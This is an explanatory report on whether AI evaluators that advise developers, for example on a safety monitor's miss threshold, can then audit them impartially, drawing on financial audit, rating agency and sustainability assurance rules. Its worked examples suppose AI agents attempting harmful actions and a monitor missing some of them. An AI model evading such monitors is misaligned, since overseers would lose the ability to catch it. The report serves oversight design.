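Experiments give auditors imaginary cases. Company records cover real audits, but they can't show what an auditor was thinking. Researchers who use these records therefore look for a link between what a company pays its auditor for other work, such as consulting or tax advice, and signs that the audit was weak.

Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002), in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, studied the fees that US companies had to disclose from 2001. Companies that paid their auditor more for other work were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts, which can be a sign that managers adjusted the figures. They also had larger discretionary accruals. Accruals are income and costs that a company records before cash changes hands, and the discretionary part is the amount above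 or below what a statistical model predicts from the company's ordinary business. Companies that paid more for the audit itself showed fewer of these signs.

In *Do Nonaudit Services Compromise Auditor Independence?*, Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) challenged this. They found that the result depended on how accruals were measured. After they adjusted for company performance, companies that bought more consulting were no more likely to inflate their profits through accruals. They also found no significant link between fees and meeting forecasts, and concluded that there was no systematic evidence that consulting fees had compromised auditors.

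That dispute is about payment. Frankel and colleagues' measure doesn't distinguish a large tax bill from a large bill for designing the accounting system, although only the second leaves the auditor checking its own work. Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004), in *Auditor Independence, Non‐Audit Services, and Restatements*, came closer to testing prior advice because they separated the fees by type. Using fees from 1995 to 2000, they compared companies that had restated their accounts (formally corrected published figures) with similar companies that hadn't. A press report, *Study: Tax Work Doesn't Compromise Auditor Objectivity*, gives the sample as 382 restating companies and 443 others.

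Companies that had paid their auditor to design and install financial information systems, or to do internal audit work, were not significantly more likely to restate their accounts. Companies that bought tax services from their auditor were less likely to restate. This is the most reassuring result about self-review in the company records, but a company restates only after somebody finds the error. If an auditor overlooks a flaw in a system it designed, the error may never be found, and the company will count as a clean case. Restatements can therefore reveal some of an auditor's reluctance to criticise its own work, but much less about the flaws it fails to notice.

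A later meta-analysis, Habib's (2012) *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, pooled earlier results and found that higher fees for other work were associated with worse financial reporting. The correlation was only 0.02, which accounts for about 0.04% of the variation between companies. Habib attributes the low figure partly to the mixture of measures that researchers had used. When these were analysed separately, high fees were associated with more manipulation of earnings and fewer warnings from auditors that a company might not survive.

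Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023), in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*, reviewed 124 publications from 1985 to 2022 and concluded that the research doesn't clearly show that these services harm the actual quality of audits. Of the 14 studies they list that look at auditors' formal opinions, six linked consulting fees to lower audit quality, six found no significant effect, one found a slight improvement, and one found different results for different services.

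Consulting could affect audits even though its average effect is near zero. Quick and colleagues explain that it could help an audit, because the auditor learns how the client's business works, and also harm it, because the auditor comes to depend on the client or has to review its own work. Company records show only the net result. A clean opinion is also hard to interpret, because the auditor may have gone easy on the client, or the auditor's consultants may have fixed the problem before the audit began. Similarly, when an evaluator advises on a monitor and then passes it, outsiders have trouble telling whether the evaluator was lenient or its advice fixed the monitor's problems.

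The research literature may be skewed too, and not necessarily towards finding harm. Habib quotes the accounting scholar Jere Francis, who noted that leading journals seldom publish replications or null results, but did so in this area after a paper by Frankel and colleagues upset the accounting establishment. Francis believed that some academics had been sympathetic to publishing refutations of that paper.

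Habib also raises a problem with the usual measure, which is the share of an auditor's fees that comes from other work. If the danger is that an auditor can't afford to lose a client, its total income from that client should matter more. Arthur Andersen earned about as much from consulting for Enron as from auditing it, before the energy company's collapse in 2001 helped to bring Andersen down. Defond and Francis, whom Habib cites, saw no evidence that the consulting caused Andersen's failures there. On this argument, an AI evaluator that gets half its income from testing one developer's models has a more serious financial conflict of interest than one that once charged a small fee for advice, even if the first has never advised anyone.

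Quick and colleagues found fairly consistent evidence that people trust audits less when the auditor also sells the client other services. Most studies of how outsiders see audits reported this effect. The auditor appears less independent even where researchers can't detect damage to the audit itself.

### Who picks the auditor and who pays it

The best evidence on auditors chosen and paid by the firms they audit comes from a field trial. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Industrial plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the regulator. The auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit when the real readings were higher.

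The trial covered 473 plants over two years. For a randomly chosen group of plants, Duflo and colleagues assigned each plant an auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common pool, and had an independent technical agency repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also tied part of the auditors' pay to accuracy. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average.

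The trial by Duflo and colleagues is much stronger evidence than a correlation between fees and accruals. They assigned plants to the new system at random, so better plants couldn't have selected themselves into it, and they had their own measurements to compare with the auditors' reports. But the trial tested the changes together, so it doesn't show how much good any one of them would have done alone.

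The regulator had set the pollution limits, which stayed the same throughout the trial, and nobody asked whether they were strict enough. Because the auditors had no part in choosing the limits, the trial tested the effects of how auditors were chosen, paid and checked, but not the effect of prior advice. If the auditors had also written the limits, random assignment might have stopped them from distorting the readings, but it wouldn't have stopped them from believing that their limits were sensible.

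Career prospects can influence auditors much as fees do. Some companies use their internal audit department as a training ground for future managers, so the auditors may one day work for the people they are auditing. In an experiment by Rose and co-authors (2013), described by Nkansa and colleagues, 74 internal auditors were more likely to side with management under this arrangement, and giving the board's audit committee more power strengthened the tendency. In an experiment with 79 internal auditors in the gaming industry, Hoos and co-authors (2018) found that auditors on this career path leaned further towards management's preferences if their department reported to senior managers than if it reported to the audit committee. Neither experiment involved prior advice, but both are relevant to evaluators who hope to be hired by an AI developer.

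### What carries over to AI evaluation

Nobody appears to have published a study of whether AI evaluators judge their own earlier advice more leniently than other people's. The argument that they do rests on analogy, which fits some parts of the problem better than others.

The Gujarat audit trial is a good comparison for measurement under financial pressure. An evaluator counting how often an AI agent cheats is in much the same position as a Gujarat auditor measuring smoke. Both report a number to be compared with a limit, and the client paying them would like it to be low. A second team could rerun the tests on the same version of the agent, as the technical agency repeated the pollution readings in Gujarat. The trial gives good reason to expect that such checks, along with changing who chooses and pays the evaluator, would lead to more honest reporting. Pooled funding for AI evaluators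 borrows from this idea.

None of these studies asked auditors to judge a standard they had written themselves, so they don't directly test whether evaluators can judge if their own target was right. The internal auditors had helped to design controls, which is closer to tuning the monitor than to proposing that it miss no more than one attack in a hundred. When they judged those controls, the profession had already defined a material weakness. An AI evaluator judging its own threshold often has no outside definition to apply. That probably leaves more room for bias, since Moore and colleagues found bias in cases they had deliberately chosen for their ambiguity. But an evaluator that only suggested a number may feel less ownership of it than an auditor feels of a system they built. The accounting research can't show which of these matters more.

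Moore's experiment can give a rough idea of the stakes. Auditors approved the doubtful accounting about 1.4 times as often when they imagined working for the company. If prior advice had a similar effect, an evaluator that would otherwise pass 20% of unsafe agents would pass about 28%. With the other figures in the earlier customer example unchanged, confidence after a pass would fall from 95% to about 93%, a small loss that a well-informed adviser might easily make up for. But the effect of advice could be larger than 1.4 times, because the experiment tested loyalty rather than advice, used a very weak form of loyalty, and involved licensed professionals who were on their guard.

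The findings that suggest consulting fees do little harm to audits by large accounting firms apply least well to AI evaluation. They come from an industry with detailed accounting rules, where auditors can be prosecuted and a firm can lose its whole business over a bad audit. AI evaluators face few comparable pressures so far, so advice could still harm their audits.

It's also unclear which kind of auditor an AI evaluator resembles. It works for a separate organisation, like the external auditors who kept their objectivity in the acquisition experiments. But an evaluator embedded in a developer, with access close to an employee's, shares offices and daily problems with the people it assesses, much as an internal auditor does. Researchers have found bias from earlier advice most often in internal auditors.

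Gramling and colleagues' result, though tentative, is the most useful one for deciding what to restrict. The leniency didn't extend beyond the subject of the advice, which supports barring an evaluator only from judging that subject.

Researchers could test AI evaluators for this bias directly and at little expense. They could ask some evaluators to write a definition of cheating, give the same definition to others, and have everyone classify the same borderline transcripts of agents at work. Later, both groups would see evidence that the definition misses a common trick and would say whether it needs to change. If the evaluators who wrote the definition defended it more often, the difference would measure self-review bias with no fee or client involved. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the one among Moore's auditors, with one overall score per person, the researchers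 would need about 115 evaluators in each group. Few specialities in AI evaluation could supply that many, although software engineers or security testers could stand in if the researchers assumed that they behave like AI evaluators.

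## How do other professions separate advice from audit?

Financial auditors, certifiers, inspectors and credit rating agencies had to decide when someone who has advised a client may also judge it long before AI evaluators did. Some of their rules ban advisers from auditing anything they advised on. Others require a set cooling-off period between the advice and the audit, and others allow an immediate audit if the adviser takes precautions, such as giving the two jobs to different staff. Most professions mix these approaches. Few of their rules mention targets, so whether advice on a target disqualifies an auditor usually depends on how broadly the rule defines advice.

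### Financial audit

Much of current US law on auditor independence is a response to the collapse of Enron. In 2002 a committee of Enron's own board reported that Arthur Andersen, the company's auditor, had charged $5.7 million, on top of its audit fees, for advice on deals with partnerships that Enron used to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Andersen then audited accounts that depended on that advice. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction for obstructing justice in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its audit business.

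Section 201 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids a firm that audits a listed company from providing certain other services to it "contemporaneously with the audit". These include bookkeeping, designing financial information systems, valuing assets, doing the company's internal audit work and performing management functions. Under Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, several of these bans don't apply if it is reasonable to conclude that the results "will not be subject to audit procedures". For services not on the list, the SEC considers general principles, including whether the work puts the accountant "in the position of auditing his or her own work".

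The Act's list of prohibited services doesn't include advice on a target. Suppose a retailer wants to limit how much stock it loses to theft and damage each year. If its auditor sets the limit at 2%, the auditor is performing a management function, which the Act forbids. If the auditor only recommends 2%, its independence depends on how the retailer uses the figure. The auditor will be checking its own advice if the retailer uses 2% to estimate losses in its accounts, but probably not if the retailer uses it only to motivate store managers.

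Rule 2-01 applies to the period that the accounts cover and the period of the audit engagement, so advice that ended before both usually doesn't disqualify the firm. This makes the US ban a little like a short cooling-off period. The Act also sets an explicit cooling-off period for people who change jobs. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or chief financial officer worked on that company's audit, as an employee of the firm, within the previous year.

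The international ethics code is broader because it doesn't rely on a list. IESBA banned auditors from providing any non-assurance service that "might create a self-review threat" if the audit client is a public interest entity (mainly listed companies, banks and insurers). The ban applies even if the auditor is unlikely to be biased. ICAEW's *Provision of non-assurance services* notes that advice and recommendations can create this threat, and that an auditor can't justify a prohibited service by arguing that its effect on the accounts was too small to matter.

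The code also allows a firm to give advice first and audit later, which is the usual order for an AI evaluator. The firm must have finished the advisory work before the audit period begins, and must show that a reasonable and informed third party would consider the threat to its independence dealt with. It might do this by having another firm evaluate or redo the advisory work, or by pointing out that a previous auditor has already audited the results.

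### Public bodies, certifiers and inspectors

Auditors of US government programmes follow *Government Auditing Standards*, known as the Yellow Book, which the US Government Accountability Office publishes. Under these standards, an auditor may provide many other services to the body it audits if that body appoints someone with "suitable skill, knowledge, or experience" to oversee the work, and if management makes the decisions and takes responsibility for the results. The auditor must also assess any remaining threats to its independence and reduce them to an acceptable level.

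The Yellow Book is unusually relevant to target-setting because many government audits judge performance, such as whether a city's buses run on time. It treats developing a body's performance measurement system as a management responsibility when that system is significant to the subject of the audit, and an auditor who takes on a management responsibility can't be independent. So an auditor could suggest that 90% of buses should arrive within five minutes of schedule and let a competent transport manager decide, but it couldn't audit punctuality after designing the system that defines "on time", collects the arrival data and sets the pass mark.

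This safeguard works only if the client can judge the advice. A developer's engineers probably know enough to reject a bad suggestion about monitoring, but they also have an interest in accepting a lax one. A city transport manager facing angry passengers may not have that interest.

Certification bodies work under stricter rules. They check whether a company's management system (its policies, responsibilities and procedures for, say, quality or security) meets a standard. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015, a certification body "shall not offer or provide management system consultancy" to anyone, even companies it doesn't plan to certify. Individuals who have consulted for a client, perhaps in an earlier job, should normally wait at least two years before taking part in its certification.

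The standard defines consultancy narrowly, so a certifier may still explain what a requirement means or point out an opportunity for improvement, as long as it doesn't supply a solution specific to that client. For instance, it could tell a company that "respond quickly to incidents" is too vague to check, but not that the company should aim to respond within four hours.

ISO/IEC 42006, which covers bodies that certify AI management systems, builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1 and keeps its ban on consultancy. But these certifiers mainly check whether a company sets objectives, assigns responsibility for them and reviews the results. They don't certify that a particular failure rate is strict enough. The ban keeps them from writing the target, but it doesn't ensure that anyone examines the target.

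The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 sorts inspection bodies, which check things such as boilers and lifts, into three types. A Type A body is independent of everyone with a stake in the item, and can't be involved in its "design, manufacture, supply, installation, purchase, ownership, use or maintenance". A Type B body inspects only for the organisation it belongs to. A Type C body may belong to an organisation that makes or services the items, and may inspect for outside customers, but the same person can't both work on an item and inspect it.

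The list of activities barred to Type A inspectors doesn't include recommending a pressure limit for a boiler. This rarely comes up, because engineers on standards committees usually write the limits. If a Type A inspector had written the limit for one customer's boiler, the relevant rule would be the general requirement to avoid activities that conflict with their independence of judgement.

### Rating agencies that advised on what they rated

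A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower or a security is to pay what it owes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled thousands of mortgages and sold securities backed by the repayments. Many investors wanted securities with a particular rating, so the bank arranging the deal needed a pool of loans that would meet that target from the start. The bank also paid the agency that gave the rating.

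The SEC's *Amendments to Rules for Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2009), which introduced the present ban, describes an allegation that credit rating agencies recommended how to put together a pool to get a desired rating and then rated the result, "in effect, rating their own work". Since April 2009, an agency registered with the SEC can't issue or maintain a rating if it, or anyone associated with it, recommended steps for obtaining that rating. The ban covers every class of rating, including those of ordinary companies.

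The SEC cited Senate testimony by John Coffee, a law professor, for the allegation. It based the ban on its belief that a rating agency would find it very hard to stay objective after giving such advice, not on a measurement of how much the advice had inflated ratings.

Rule 17g-5, which contains the ban, treats advice more harshly than most payments. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), an agency may be paid by the company it rates, and may sell that company other services, if it discloses these conflicts and has written policies for managing them. The SEC's *Credit Rating Agency Independence Study* (2013) calls these conflicts "managed" rather than "prohibited". Payment is prohibited only in more extreme cases, such as when a client that requested a rating supplied 10% or more of the agency's revenue in the previous year. The Gujarat trial gives some reason to doubt that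 advice should be treated more harshly, since the evidence that auditors are more honest when the client doesn't choose or pay them is stronger than the evidence about advice.

Several rating agencies asked the SEC to let them disclose and manage the advice conflict as well. Some suggested that an affiliated company could give the advice behind an information barrier, similar to the firewalls some AI evaluators put between the staff who audit a developer and those who advise it. The SEC refused. It thought the analysts could come under pressure despite the barrier, since an affiliate that sells advice on getting good ratings does well only if its clients get them, and the same owners profit from both businesses. A nonprofit evaluator that gives free advice has less at stake financially, but its leaders still answer for both teams and care about the reputation of both.

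The SEC allowed credit rating agencies to give feedback but not to recommend changes. In the SEC's example, an agency may run a pool of mortgages through its model and tell the bank that too many of the loans are in one region for the rating it wants. If the analyst also recommends which loans to swap, the agency breaks the rule. The bank must decide for itself what to change, and the agency must then treat the new pool as a new deal.

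Some people thought even this feedback should be illegal. The SEC replied that investors want securities with specific ratings, so a bank that couldn't adjust its pool might end up with something it couldn't sell. It added that restricting information would make ratings harder to understand. The SEC hoped the ban would encourage agencies to publish more about their methods, leaving them less to explain in private.

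But a client can learn from feedback much of what it would learn from advice. Rating agencies generally made their models available, so a bank could test one pool after another until it found the cheapest one that just earned the rating, without anyone's advice. An AI developer could similarly try versions of its system on an evaluator's test until one just passed. SecureBio guards against this by keeping its tasks private, but this makes its test harder for outsiders to check than the rating agencies' models were.

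In the ratings case, the bank chose the target rating and the agency wrote the model used to decide whether a pool of assets deserved it. The SEC banned agencies from coaching clients to pass, but still let them write their own models. Under the same approach, proposing a target failure rate of one in a hundred wouldn't necessarily disqualify an evaluator, but explaining how to retrain the monitor to reach it would.

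The comparison fails if the evaluator tailored the threshold to one developer. A rating agency's model applies to every bank, so an agency that loosened it for one client would have to loosen it for all, and investors could see the results across many deals. A threshold written for a single developer gets no such scrutiny. The SEC also barred anyone who develops or approves an agency's methods from negotiating fees, out of concern that they might hesitate to make a model stricter if that would upset clients. It offered to consider exempting small agencies from this rule, since they may lack the staff to divide the work. Many AI evaluators are small enough to have the same problem.

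### Emissions targets and the firms that check them

Companies increasingly publish sustainability reports, and accountants or other specialists provide assurance on them. The same firms may also advise companies on climate targets, so this is the closest parallel to an AI evaluator that recommends a threshold.

Suppose a firm advises a manufacturer to cut its emissions by 40% by 2035, starting from the 1,000,000 tonnes it emitted in 2025. In 2029 the manufacturer reports emissions of 820,000 tonnes and correctly says it is ahead of schedule, since a steady decline from 2025 would have brought them to 840,000 tonnes. But 2025 was an unusually busy year, and the manufacturer emitted only 900,000 tonnes in 2024. A steady decline towards a 40% cut from the 2024 level would have brought emissions to about 736,000 tonnes by 2029, so the manufacturer would be well behind. The adviser's choice of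 base year can therefore determine whether the company is on track, even if its emissions are measured accurately.

IESBA's *International Ethics Standards for Sustainability Assurance* (2025) contains a two-part test for cases like this. A service might create a self-review threat if there is a risk that its results will form part of, or affect, the information on which the firm gives its opinion, and that the assurance team will evaluate or rely on judgements the firm made while providing the service. Both parts apply if the manufacturer asks its adviser for assurance on the statement that it is ahead of schedule, because the target affects the statement and the team would have to rely on the choice of 2025 as the base year.

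If the manufacturer is a public interest entity, the firm can't provide the service at all. IESBA reasons that the public expects more independence from those who check such companies, and that in their case safeguards "are not capable of being applied" to reduce a self-review threat to an acceptable level. If the manufacturer is a smaller private company, the firm may go ahead with safeguards, such as using different staff for the advice or having someone who took no part in it review the assurance work. IESBA therefore bans or permits the same advice depending on how many people are likely to rely on the opinion. That reasoning would favour a ban for the largest AI developers, whose safety claims matter to far more people than their shareholders.

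IESBA's *Summary of Prohibitions in the IESSA* (2025), a staff guide to the same standards, lists "valuations and advisory services on forward-looking information" among the services banned if they might create a self-review threat. It doesn't mention emissions targets, but advice on what a company should emit in 2035 looks like advice on forward-looking information, and the general test would probably prohibit it anyway.

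However, the ban applies only if the advice affects the information on which the firm gives its opinion. IESBA clarified this in its *Basis for Conclusions* (2025) after some respondents to its consultation asked what would happen if a firm gave an opinion on only part of a report. The manufacturer's adviser could therefore give assurance on the 820,000 tonnes, as long as its opinion didn't cover the target or the claim about progress and the advice hadn't affected how the manufacturer counts its emissions.

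This distinction is sensible, and it matches the finding by Gramling and colleagues that auditors were lenient only on the subject of their advice. But a company that wants to keep a friendly adviser could leave the target out of the opinion and print it alongside, and a reader might assume that the firm had checked the target too. An AI developer could do the same by hiring its adviser to verify only its monitor's miss rate.

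The standards also have an exception for advice that arises during the assurance work. A firm may recommend improvements to a client's controls, propose a correction, or advise on whether the methods behind a figure are appropriate, provided it doesn't take over management's decisions. Even for a public interest entity, the firm doesn't have to treat this advice as a self-review threat. Auditors need to be able to tell clients what is wrong. So the firm could probably tell the manufacturer that 2025 was an unrepresentative base year, but choosing a new base year and a new percentage would go well beyond commenting on a finding.

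When a client becomes a public interest entity, for example by listing its shares, the firm's earlier advice doesn't automatically end the relationship. The firm must have followed the rules that applied at the time, must stop any service that is now prohibited as soon as practicable, and must agree with the client's board on how to address any remaining threats. The firm might recommend that another firm review or repeat the affected assurance work. A fast-growing AI developer could well be in this position if it took informal advice when few people relied on its claims.

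Some respondents argued that IESBA shouldn't copy the rules for financial audit into such a new field, where firms' services are still changing. A few preferred general principles, with specific services added later. IESBA kept its list of services because it wanted the two kinds of assurance to have equivalent rules, and because a different list might suggest that anything missing from it was allowed. It let firms finish some existing contracts, but limited this to one reporting cycle after its oversight board worried that firms might misuse a longer grace period. People who think AI evaluation is too new for strict rules make much the same argument as those respondents.

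According to IESBA's *Sustainability Reporting and Assurance*, the standards apply to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, with some provisions about companies' value chains applying from July 2028. By June 2026, ten jurisdictions had adopted them or a local equivalent, including Australia, where they had applied since January, while the United States was still considering adoption. The standards are meant for all assurance providers, including non-accountants, so they offer a model for AI evaluators, most of whom aren't accountants either. But nobody has yet seen how the ban works over several years, or how many companies will narrow the scope of their assurance to avoid it.

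### Applying the rules to an AI evaluator

None of these rules governs the evaluator that recommended the monitor's limit of one missed attack in a hundred. But they can be applied by analogy, with the developer's claim to meet the limit as the thing being audited.

| Rule | Could the same evaluator certify the monitor? |
|---|---|
| US financial audit | Probably, if the advice ended before the period under audit; otherwise probably not |
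| IESBA, public interest entities | Not while still advising on the limit; afterwards, only if an informed outsider would consider the threat dealt with |
| IESBA, other clients | Yes, with safeguards such as separate staff |
| Yellow Book | Yes, if a competent person at the developer chose the figure; no, if the evaluator designed the measurement system |
| ISO/IEC 17021-1 | No, since it shouldn't have given the advice at all |
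| ISO/IEC 17020, Type A | Perhaps, but not if it also helped to build the monitor |
| Rule 17g-5 | Perhaps, but not if it also advised on how to reach the limit |

The rules disagree most about whether an evaluator that only recommended a figure may audit the system. They mostly agree that an evaluator shouldn't certify a monitor it helped to build, although a Type C inspection body could do so if it used different staff.

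One reason for the gap may be that auditors in other professions seldom write the criteria they apply. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audit systems in fields from finance to health care and found that nearly all of them had specific standards and rules defining what an audit covers. Organic food inspectors, for instance, work to a federal standard. An inspector who advises a farmer on meeting that standard may have a conflict of interest, but did not write the standard. AI evaluators often have no such standard, so they are more likely to judge a system against a target they helped set.

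Cooling-off periods are a poor solution when an evaluator audits a system against a target it helped set. They suit conflicts that fade, such as friendship with a client or the hope of a job there. IESBA's sustainability standards, for example, require the leader of an assurance engagement for a public interest entity to step away for five years after seven in the role, mainly to stop the relationship from becoming too close. But an evaluator that recommended a target in 2026 would still be auditing against its own recommendation in 2028, even if it had new staff and some distance from the original argument.

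Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people who move between the frontier AI industry and auditing, in either direction. These would help with loyalty to former or future employers, but they wouldn't stop an evaluator from auditing a threshold it helped set if nobody had changed jobs. To prevent that, it would make more sense to exclude the evaluator for as long as the threshold remains in use. AI developers revise their safety frameworks often, so the exclusion might last only a few months, or it might last much longer than two years if the developer keeps the threshold.

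## How does internal supervision differ from external audit?

Internal supervision steers work while it is under way, whereas an external audit judges a claim for people outside the company. For example, if a developer's agents move on to riskier work, a threshold of one missed attack in a hundred may become too lax. A supervisor then has to notice, propose a new figure and see that the engineers meet it. An evaluator that recommends a target and then helps the developer reach it is supervising, even if its contract calls it an independent assessor.

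### Five differences

| | Internal supervisor | External auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it answers to | The developer's managers and board | The people who rely on its report, even if the developer pays |
| What it can see | Almost anything, including drafts and failed attempts | Whatever the contract or the law allows |
| Whether it can order a change or a halt | Often, if its job carries that authority | No, but it can refuse to give a favourable conclusion |
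| When it acts | Throughout the work | At set times, usually after the developer has made a claim |
| Who reads the result | Managers and some staff | Outsiders |

Timing matters most when something breaks between audits. Suppose a software update raises the monitor's miss rate from 0.8% to 3%, and the agents attempt 20 harmful actions a week. A safety team that stages 500 attacks every week would see the monitor's misses rise from about 4 to about 15, and could reverse the update within days. An auditor who arrived 20 weeks later would find the same fault, but by then the monitor would have missed about 12 real attempts.

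Internal supervisors also know more than external auditors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, concedes that developers have much more context on their own training runs than outsiders can feasibly build up. An employee may hear over lunch that a colleague dropped a test because the monitor kept failing it, whereas an auditor can't ask about the test without knowing it existed.

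An auditor's refusal matters only if someone insists on a favourable conclusion. A listed company needs audited accounts, but a developer can generally release a model whatever its evaluator thought of it. Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models for Anthropic and OpenAI, says evaluators have no veto. He says they can document a risk the developer missed and so force it to make an informed decision (凤凰网科技, *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI*, 2026, a Chinese report based on CNBC's coverage).

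The question of who may read the result can decide whether something was an audit at all. In *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, partly because it had done that early work under a non-disclosure agreement. Some later reviews fall in between. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, which is reassuring about that review, but a reader can't know whether a harsher one would have appeared. (METR's newer agreement with Anthropic removes the veto.)

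### The three lines model

Large companies often organise their internal checks around the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line is the managers who run an activity and are responsible for its risks. The second line is specialists in areas such as risk, security and compliance, who help set limits, monitor how managers keep to them, and challenge decisions. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the first two lines are doing their jobs. The board oversees all three lines, while external auditors and regulators are outside the company.

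In the monitoring example, the engineering manager who lets agents edit code owns the risk. The safety team proposes a limit of one missed attack in a hundred and tests the monitor every week. An internal auditor would check whether the safety team ran those tests and whether anyone acted when the monitor failed one.

Internal auditors work for the company they audit, so their independence depends on whom they report to. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), the head of internal audit should answer directly to the board, which authorises that person's appointment and removal. The standards describe a threat to independence when the head of audit reports to the chief financial officer and has to audit the treasury department, which reports to the same officer. They also list budget cuts that prevent auditors from doing their work as a threat.

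AI developers have most of these functions, but they don't fit the model neatly. A safety team that builds a monitor owns part of the risk, whereas one that tests a monitor built by colleagues is overseeing it. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team is closer to internal audit because it reviews the company's own reports on sabotage risk. Whether it is equivalent to internal audit depends on whether it can take a disagreement to the board without going through the managers who approved the report.

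OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is an example of internal supervision. Under the 2025 version of the company's safety framework, the group reviews evidence about a model's capabilities and safeguards and makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which makes the decisions. A board committee can review those decisions.

Anthropic's equivalent, the responsible scaling officer, has more power. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first framework, in 2023, committed it to appoint this officer and to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Under the current framework, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the officer proposes changes to the policy, oversees its implementation, decides what it means and approves decisions to develop or deploy models. The officer therefore oversees the policy but also accepts risk as a manager would,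 and can read an ambiguous threshold generously and then approve the release. As partial protection, staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who doesn't answer to the officer, and at least one board member receives any report about the officer's own conduct.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer approve each risk report before sharing it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and appoint some of its directors. The board and the Trust must give their own approval only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models. The two executives therefore make ordinary decisions to continue or halt. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report,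 and it must approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026).

The governance measures in Anthropic's policy don't include an internal audit department that reports to the board. The nearest substitutes are regular internal reviews and, about once a year, a third-party check on whether the company followed its main procedures. The third party doesn't assess outcomes, so it could confirm that the right people approved a risk report in the right order without considering whether they should have approved it.

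### Auditing an activity one ran or advised on

Internal auditors constantly switch between advising colleagues and checking their work, so their standards directly address the problem of auditing work they helped shape. The rules depend on what the auditor did before.

An auditor who was responsible for an activity must refrain from assessing it. The standards presume that the auditor's objectivity is impaired for 12 months after the responsibility ends, so someone who ran a developer's monitoring team until March 2026 couldn't audit the monitoring before March 2027. The 12 months are a minimum because the duty to refrain has no end date. An auditor who is still defending the old system after two years should not assess it.

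An auditor who only gave advice on an activity doesn't have to wait a fixed period before auditing it. The head of the audit department must first confirm that the nature of the advice doesn't impair objectivity, and must choose staff accordingly, which could mean giving the audit to a colleague who wasn't involved in the advice. If the head is responsible for the activity, someone outside the department must oversee the audit. If the head has run an activity temporarily, a third party must provide assurance on it during that time and for 12 months afterwards. Under the standards, people may reasonably doubt the head's objectivity for longer than that.

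The 12-month presumption applies to auditors who had responsibility, not to those who only gave advice, which the standards define as advising without taking on management responsibilities. But if a manager simply adopted whatever limit the auditor wrote, the auditor came close to setting it, and it is more sensible to apply the presumption.

If a conflict of interest comes to light only after the audit, the head of audit must discuss it with the people affected, such as managers and the board, and decide what to do. The head of audit doesn't have to tell the public, which is reasonable for an audit of a company's stockroom but less so for an audit of a system whose failure could hurt outsiders.

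### When an outsider supervises

The difference between internal supervision and external audit doesn't depend on who employs the adviser. Companies can outsource their entire internal audit department, and the Institute of Internal Auditors still treats the work as internal audit. An outside evaluator can likewise take over part of the internal supervision, often without anyone deciding that it should.

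Suppose an evaluator recommends the one-in-a-hundred limit in January. In March the monitor is missing 2% of staged attacks, mostly ones that agents spread over several days, so the evaluator suggests keeping longer logs. In May the agents gain access to customer records, and the evaluator recommends halving the limit. These are all good suggestions, but the evaluator is doing an internal safety team's job by setting limits, watching performance and asking for corrections.

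In September the developer asks the same evaluator to certify the monitor. If the evaluator had contributed only the figure in January, it would have one judgement of its own to reconsider. Because it also watched the monitor all summer, it has several, including what it didn't report. If it never mentioned a gap during the summer, it can't report that gap in September without admitting that it missed it.

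Auditors have to say what is wrong, and one round of recommendations doesn't turn them into supervisors. Anthropic asks its external reviewers to recommend ways to reduce risk, as well as to give their view of its reasoning. But it plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, so a reviewer that stayed for a year could see two to four reports, and each one after the first might describe safeguards the reviewer had asked for. The reviewer could still usefully say whether Anthropic had made the changes, but someone else would be better placed to say whether they were the right ones.

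### Why internal review doesn't assure the public

Anthropic's policy page shows both the value and the limits of a company checking itself. In October 2024, a year after adopting its first framework, Anthropic reported how well it had followed the framework. It had finished its most recent evaluations three days late. Some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer. The policy also required tests designed to show that the model was still a safe distance from the next threshold, but in one area the tests weren't designed to do this. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

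The review led the company to track gaps in its testing and to extend the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because it thought rushing made the tests worse. That may well be true, but an internal supervisor who finds that the team has missed a deadline can move the deadline, and an outsider can't tell from the announcement whether the company chose the new interval because it was safer or because it was easier to meet.

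An outsider also can't tell whether the list was complete, because a company hiding a serious lapse could have published the same short list of minor ones. This is not evidence that Anthropic did so, but it means the review was mostly useful to people inside the company, who could look up the test results and dispute the conclusions. Anthropic now promises to share an unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees, but that too mainly helps people who already have access.

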